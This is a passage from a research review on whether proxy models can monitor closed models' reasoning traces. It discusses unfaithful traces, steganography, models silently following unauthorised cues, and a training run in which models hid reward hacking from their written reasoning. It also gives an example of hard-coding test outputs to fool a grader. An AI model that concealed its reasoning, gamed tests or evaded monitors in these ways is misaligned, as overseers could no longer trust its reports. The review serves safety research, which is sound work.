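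Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own states had an advantage of about 5 percent, which grew in the later layers. On mathematics they had no advantage, even in the later layers. Private information seems to consist partly of whether a model has recalled a particular fact, which another model cannot work out from the question. The researchers gave the probes only the question, so the advantage could be larger or smaller after a long trace. A trace may state the recalled fact, which a proxy can then use, or leave out a doubt that remains in the target's activations.

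### What hidden states add to other signals

A probe can have a high AUROC even if hidden states add no information beyond signals that are easier to collect. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first built a baseline from everything available outside the hidden states: the answer, its form and wording, the prompt, and confidence signals. The confidence signals were token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples and, on one task, stated confidence. They then added a probe on the generating model's hidden states and measured how much AUROC improved.

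The tests used two cybersecurity tasks, multiple-choice questions and open recall. In open recall, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and any answer containing a nonexistent number counted as an error.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
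| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On open recall, the hidden states predicted errors well on their own but added almost nothing to a prediction based on the number the model gave. That number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, partly because the same numbers could appear in both training and test data. This left so little room for improvement that open recall is a less informative test of hidden states than the multiple-choice task.

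Part of the multiple-choice gain from hidden states could also be obtained from the text. Llama usually explained its choice, but the original baseline included only the option it selected. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar overlap between hidden states and question difficulty. In that study, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across different questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

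Singh and colleagues did not run a test of this kind. Their classifier combines activations with perplexity, answer length, word overlap and HHEM's score, and the importance of its attention features doesn't show how much accuracy would fall without them. The closest figure for a proxy comes from Rathmayr and colleagues, who got a gain of 0.060 by adding a 14B model's hidden states to LettuceDetect. However, their baseline was a single text classifier, much narrower than Li and colleagues' baseline.

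Hidden states helped far more when Li and colleagues removed the confidence signals. On the multiple-choice test, Qwen's baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.257. For Llama, the gain rose to 0.222. An outsider with one response from a closed model and no token probabilities has a baseline about as weak as this, so the target's hidden states would help a lot. But the outsider can't access them, and part of their value may come from the target's private state. Sampling the target again would restore some of the missing signals, and a proxy's hidden states might supply others, but none of these studies measured how much a proxy would help such an outsider.

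## Studies of what reasoning text passes on and leaves out

A proxy method works only if the target's reasoning trace contains what the outsider wants to know and the proxy draws much the same conclusions from it as the target would. Researchers have tested the first condition by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. They have tested the second by giving one model's traces to another.

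### Giving one model's trace to another

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, exchanged traces among five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One model reasoned about a question. The researchers then put its trace between a second model's thinking markers, as if that model had written it, and had the second model answer.

Many traces state the answer, so the second model could copy it. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that gave the answer and leave the rest unchanged. This makes the experiment close to the theoretical case in which the trace omits its conclusion.

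The researchers used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, where the model must calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes, and 100 examples of a task where the model receives five input-output pairs and must describe the rule that connects them. On MedCalc-Bench, two models gave the same answer 25 percent of the time without a shared trace and up to 66 percent with one. On the rule-finding task, where the researchers scored how similar the answers were, agreement rose from 54 to 62 percent.

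When a model wrote two traces for the same MedCalc-Bench question, one by always choosing the most probable token and one by random sampling, its two answers matched between 20 and about 50 percent of the time. Two models given the same trace could agree more often than this, which suggests that the text largely determines the answer.

The table gives the percentage of MedCalc-Bench questions that each model got right after reading each model's trace, with stated answers removed.

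| Trace written by | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | gpt-oss 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO 32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

These results are encouraging for a small proxy with a stronger target. OpenThinker got 18 percent right without a reasoning trace, but 37 to 44 percent with a trace from one of the three stronger models, about the same as those models' own scores. It did best with the trace from gpt-oss, the only one of the five models not from the Qwen series.

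Nemotron, the smallest model, depended more on stated conclusions. It got 38 to 41 percent of questions right with the three stronger models' full traces, and 26 to 34 percent with the answers removed. OpenThinker lost at most three points. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 questions, but Nemotron's score fell with all three models' traces. A proxy of about this size may therefore need the target's traces to include its conclusions, as many of the mathematics traces in the EAT experiments did.

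Pal and colleagues compared the final answers models gave after complete traces. They did not measure entropy or cut traces partway, so their results do not show whether two models become certain at the same point in the text.

### Agreement on wrong answers

A shared trace also leads models to the same mistakes. Weak reasoning sometimes misled even stronger models. Without a trace, gpt-oss answered 45 percent of the questions correctly, but only 24 percent with Nemotron's trace and 26 percent with OpenThinker's.

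The published accuracies set a minimum for how often the models shared errors. No source of traces raised the five models' average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench above 41 percent, even with the answers left in, so two models can both be right at most 41 percent of the time on average. If they agree 66 percent of the time, they must agree on a wrong answer at least 25 percent of the time, which is more than a third of their agreement. Some of the benchmark's reference answers were faulty, but the agreement results barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis with a corrected version.

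Training can increase agreement without making the answers more accurate, so a rise in agreement alone doesn't show whether accuracy improved. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning, then gave their traces to the same five readers. With traces from a 1.5B DeepSeek model, the readers' agreement rose from 11 to 39 percent after training, while their accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. With traces from a 3B Llama model, agreement rose from 25 to 46 percent and accuracy from 25 to 44 percent.

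The same influence may affect people. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated traces for clarity, and their ratings matched agreement between models more closely than accuracy. But the comparison covered only four sources of traces, and the researchers often lacked the medical knowledge to check the calculations.

### Writing a trace by perplexity

Pal and colleagues also tried to produce traces that carry over better from one model to another. Their method uses a second model's perplexity to choose the text as it is written:

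1. Two generator models each propose three continuations of up to 15 tokens.
2. A third model, the evaluator, computes the perplexity of each proposal.
3. The program adds the proposal with the lowest perplexity to the trace.
4. All the models continue from the longer trace, until a generator proposes to end the reasoning or the trace reaches its maximum length.

This procedure removes wording particular to one model. It improved agreement, but average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench was 38 to 40 percent, about the same as the 39 percent with the best single model's traces. Agreement on MedCalc-Bench was highest with gpt-oss as the evaluator, but gpt-oss worked better as a generator on the rule-finding task.

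The method has to control every sentence of the reasoning, so an outsider cannot apply it to a closed model. Its most relevant result for monitoring is that choosing the least surprising sentences made models agree more but did not make them correct more often. Low perplexity under a second model is therefore weak evidence that a line of reasoning is sound.

### Predicting failure from another model's traces

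A proxy could also look for signs of failure in how a trace is organised. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether different models share such signs. Their program splits a trace into steps and has Llama-3.1-8B label how each earlier step relates to each later one, for example as a premise, as background or as a repetition. It merges repeated steps, leaving a network of steps and links. A small classifier then uses the position of each step and the type and strength of each link, but none of the text, to predict whether the final answer is right.

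The traces came from three models answering GPQA science questions. Two were DeepSeek models distilled from R1, and the third was Xiaomi's MiMo, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. When Banfi and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same model's traces, it was right 65 to 71 percent of the time. A classifier that used only trace length was right 58 to 66 percent of the time.

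The next table shows how well the classifier transfers. It gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, in percent. Guessing would score about 50 or slightly less.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek 7B | Tested on DeepSeek 14B | Tested on MiMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo 7B | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

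Testing a classifier on a different model from the one it was trained on lowered the score by about three points on average. Banfi and colleagues emphasise that a classifier trained on MiMo scored 60.7 on the 7B DeepSeek model, while the reverse scored only 50.0. They conclude that reinforcement learning produces richer reasoning structures, from which a classifier learns more general patterns. But even the classifier trained on MiMo's own traces scored only 51.5 on MiMo, because MiMo's failures are hard to detect from structure. Compared with a classifier trained on the test model itself, the transferred classifier lost 1.3 points on DeepSeek and 1.5 on MiMo, so transfer was about equally good in both directions.

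Structure also reveals only some kinds of failure. A related classifier recognised about two thirds of redundant steps but only 8 percent of steps with a false or unsupported claim. This is unsurprising because a false claim can have the same place in an argument as a true one.

The structural score correlated only weakly (−0.16) with the entropy of the target's own tokens, so the two could complement each other. With five answers to each MMLU-Pro question, picking one at random was right 43.2 percent of the time, picking by structure 54.5 percent, and picking by structure and entropy together 56.1 percent. A proxy's entropy might add less than the target's did. The structural score needs only text, so an outsider could compute it for any raw trace. However, labelling the links took more than two minutes per trace on a consumer graphics card, which is too slow for deciding when to stop a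 model that is still writing.

### Why important reasoning may be in the text

These experiments show that a proxy can use much of what a trace contains, but they provide less evidence about what the trace leaves out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that important reasoning will appear in the trace. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

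The first reason they give is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves from lower layers to higher ones as the model processes a token. A result from the higher layers can return to the lower ones only as a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write their reasoning down even when the task doesn't require it. Models that exploit a flaw in a task have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces.

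On a hard problem, the target has to write down many of its intermediate results. This necessity supports using a proxy to tell when reasoning has settled, but it gives much less support for using one to detect misconduct. A decision to accept a hinted answer or fake a test result may not require a long calculation, so the target may not need to write it down. A monitor then has to rely on the target's propensity to write it down anyway, which Korbak and colleagues do not consider generally robust. They warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, since a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations.

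They also expect several changes in training and design to make traces less informative. Rewarding only final answers may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding the trace itself may train a model to write whatever scores well. Even training on final answers can affect the trace, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could let a model reason at length without writing anything.

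Some of this has since happened. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can complete many more tasks without a written trace. Google has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible. With such models, a proxy might more often have to work with traces that leave out steps the target no longer needs to write.

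Another concern is whether models can deliberately control what appears in their reasoning. OpenAI found this ability substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in two of its earlier models. Google found it no higher in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for length. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily use that ability to deceive.

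### Three kinds of unfaithful trace

A trace is unfaithful if it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen, and each would affect a proxy differently.

In post-hoc rationalisation, the target model determines its answer before writing an argument for it. The proxy can follow that argument to the same answer, so the proxy's entropy falls and an outsider can safely stop the target. But the argument wrongly explains why the target gave that answer.

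In the second kind, the target needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the tokens do not describe that computation. The proxy cannot reconstruct the missing steps, so the outsider would stop the target late, as would also happen when the text omits a conclusion.

The third kind is steganography, in which a model encodes information in its choice or order of words. A proxy that can't decode this information would respond only to the text's ordinary meaning. If that meaning pointed clearly to one answer and the hidden information pointed to another, the proxy would predict the wrong answer with low entropy.

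To detect rationalisation, researchers plant a cue and check whether the trace mentions it. To detect undescribed computation, they alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance changes, and to detect steganography, they paraphrase it. None of the three leading American developers publishes results from a full set of these tests, so readers can't use their figures to compare how often different models' traces omit what drove the answer.

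### Answers that follow an unmentioned cue

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, ran the cue test on six open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They added one of eight kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics. Each cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, pointed to a wrong answer. Another language model judged whether the trace or the response mentioned using the cue.

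The cues switched about 27 percent of the smaller models' answers to the suggested one, and about 20 percent of the larger models' answers. Some cues had a much stronger effect. When the prompt offered information that the model was not authorised to use, Qwen3-14B adopted the suggested answer on 82.1 percent of the ethics questions, compared with 66.4 percent for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The models often concealed their use of such cues, but they more often acknowledged and corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as the models' own earlier work.

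To estimate how often a cue changed the answer without being mentioned, Yang and colleagues multiplied two rates:

$$(1 - \text{share of outputs that mention the cue}) \times \text{share of answers that the cue changed}$$

If a model mentions the cue in 70 percent of its outputs and changes 20 percent of its answers, an estimated 6 percent of its answers change silently, with no mention of the cue. This assumes that the model is equally likely to mention the cue whether or not it follows it. The true figure could be as high as 20 percent if the model mentions the cue mainly when rejecting it, and would be zero if it always admits following it. The formula is therefore useful for comparing models, but counting the silent changes directly would better measure what a monitor would miss.

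The study also had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite monitor the traces for signs of misconduct. The monitor missed few of the changed answers but raised many false alarms. In 54.7 percent of Qwen3-14B's outputs, the model resisted the cue but the monitor still raised an alarm, a figure that again comes from multiplying two rates. Mentioning a cue seems to have made innocent reasoning look suspicious.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

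A training run at Google shows how quickly omissions can increase. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the training program grades a task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives the measurements. The run was small and was not part of training Argon or any other production model.

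During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

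The 61 percent fall was in suspicious words, not in hacks. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as their typical features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words would then have suggested a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

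A monitor that recognises a hack only when the trace mentions it could catch at most 88.8 percent of hacks at the start of this run and 63.6 percent at the end. A better monitor model would not raise that limit, but a monitor that also examined the finished program might catch some of the remaining hacks. An outsider who receives only a summary could miss more, because the summary may omit an admission in the raw trace.

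### What a proxy would register

Suppose a target has to write a function that sorts lists, and the grading program tests it on only three lists. The target can write a real sorting routine or cheat by hard-coding the three expected outputs. The two programs diverge at some token. The table below gives invented probabilities that a proxy might assign to the two options at that token, after reading the trace and the program so far.

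| What the trace plans | What the target writes | Real routine | Stored outputs | Entropy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real routine | Real routine | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Stored outputs, openly | Stored outputs | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Real routine | Stored outputs | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| No method given | Stored outputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first three cases have the same entropy, although one program is honest and two are not. Low entropy means only that the text makes the next token predictable. EAT would distinguish even less, because honest and dishonest programs could begin with the same function header.

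Cross-model perplexity is based on surprise, which is high when the target writes something its trace did not make predictable. This could help detect some silent hacks. But surprise is low when the hack is openly planned in the trace, where a person would spot it at once. Surprise can also be high for harmless reasons, such as when the target switches to a different honest method. Averaging over a long program would dilute it, as in a long mathematical solution.

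A rationalised answer is even harder to detect. If a model chooses A because of the professor's opinion and then writes a plausible argument for A, the proxy's entropy and surprise may both be low. A proxy that answered the question by itself, without the cue, might choose a different option. That would be evidence that A is wrong, but not of why the target chose it. High entropy isn't evidence of concealment either, since a hard question or a weak proxy also produces it.

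### Evidence on misconduct

The successful monitors of reasoning traces have relied on the traces' content. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in traces that a stronger reasoning model had written during training on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better than a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions and outputs. This setup resembles a proxy because one model examines another's text, but the score came from GPT-4o's judgement of what the trace described, not from entropy or perplexity.

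Wang and colleagues used a proxy model's entropy to decide when to stop a model's reasoning, and Gorbett and Jana used a second model's perplexity to find wrong answers. Chan and colleagues predicted unsafe responses from the target model's own activations. None of these studies used a proxy's entropy or perplexity to detect misconduct in a closed model's trace, so there is no measured detection rate for that use.

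To measure one, researchers would need honest and dishonest traces from the same tasks, because differences in difficulty or length could otherwise produce the same result. They would also need to compare the statistic with a monitor like GPT-4o that reads the same text. Silent hacks would be the most informative cases, and the proxy's surprise at the finished program would be a more promising signal than its entropy at the end of the reasoning.
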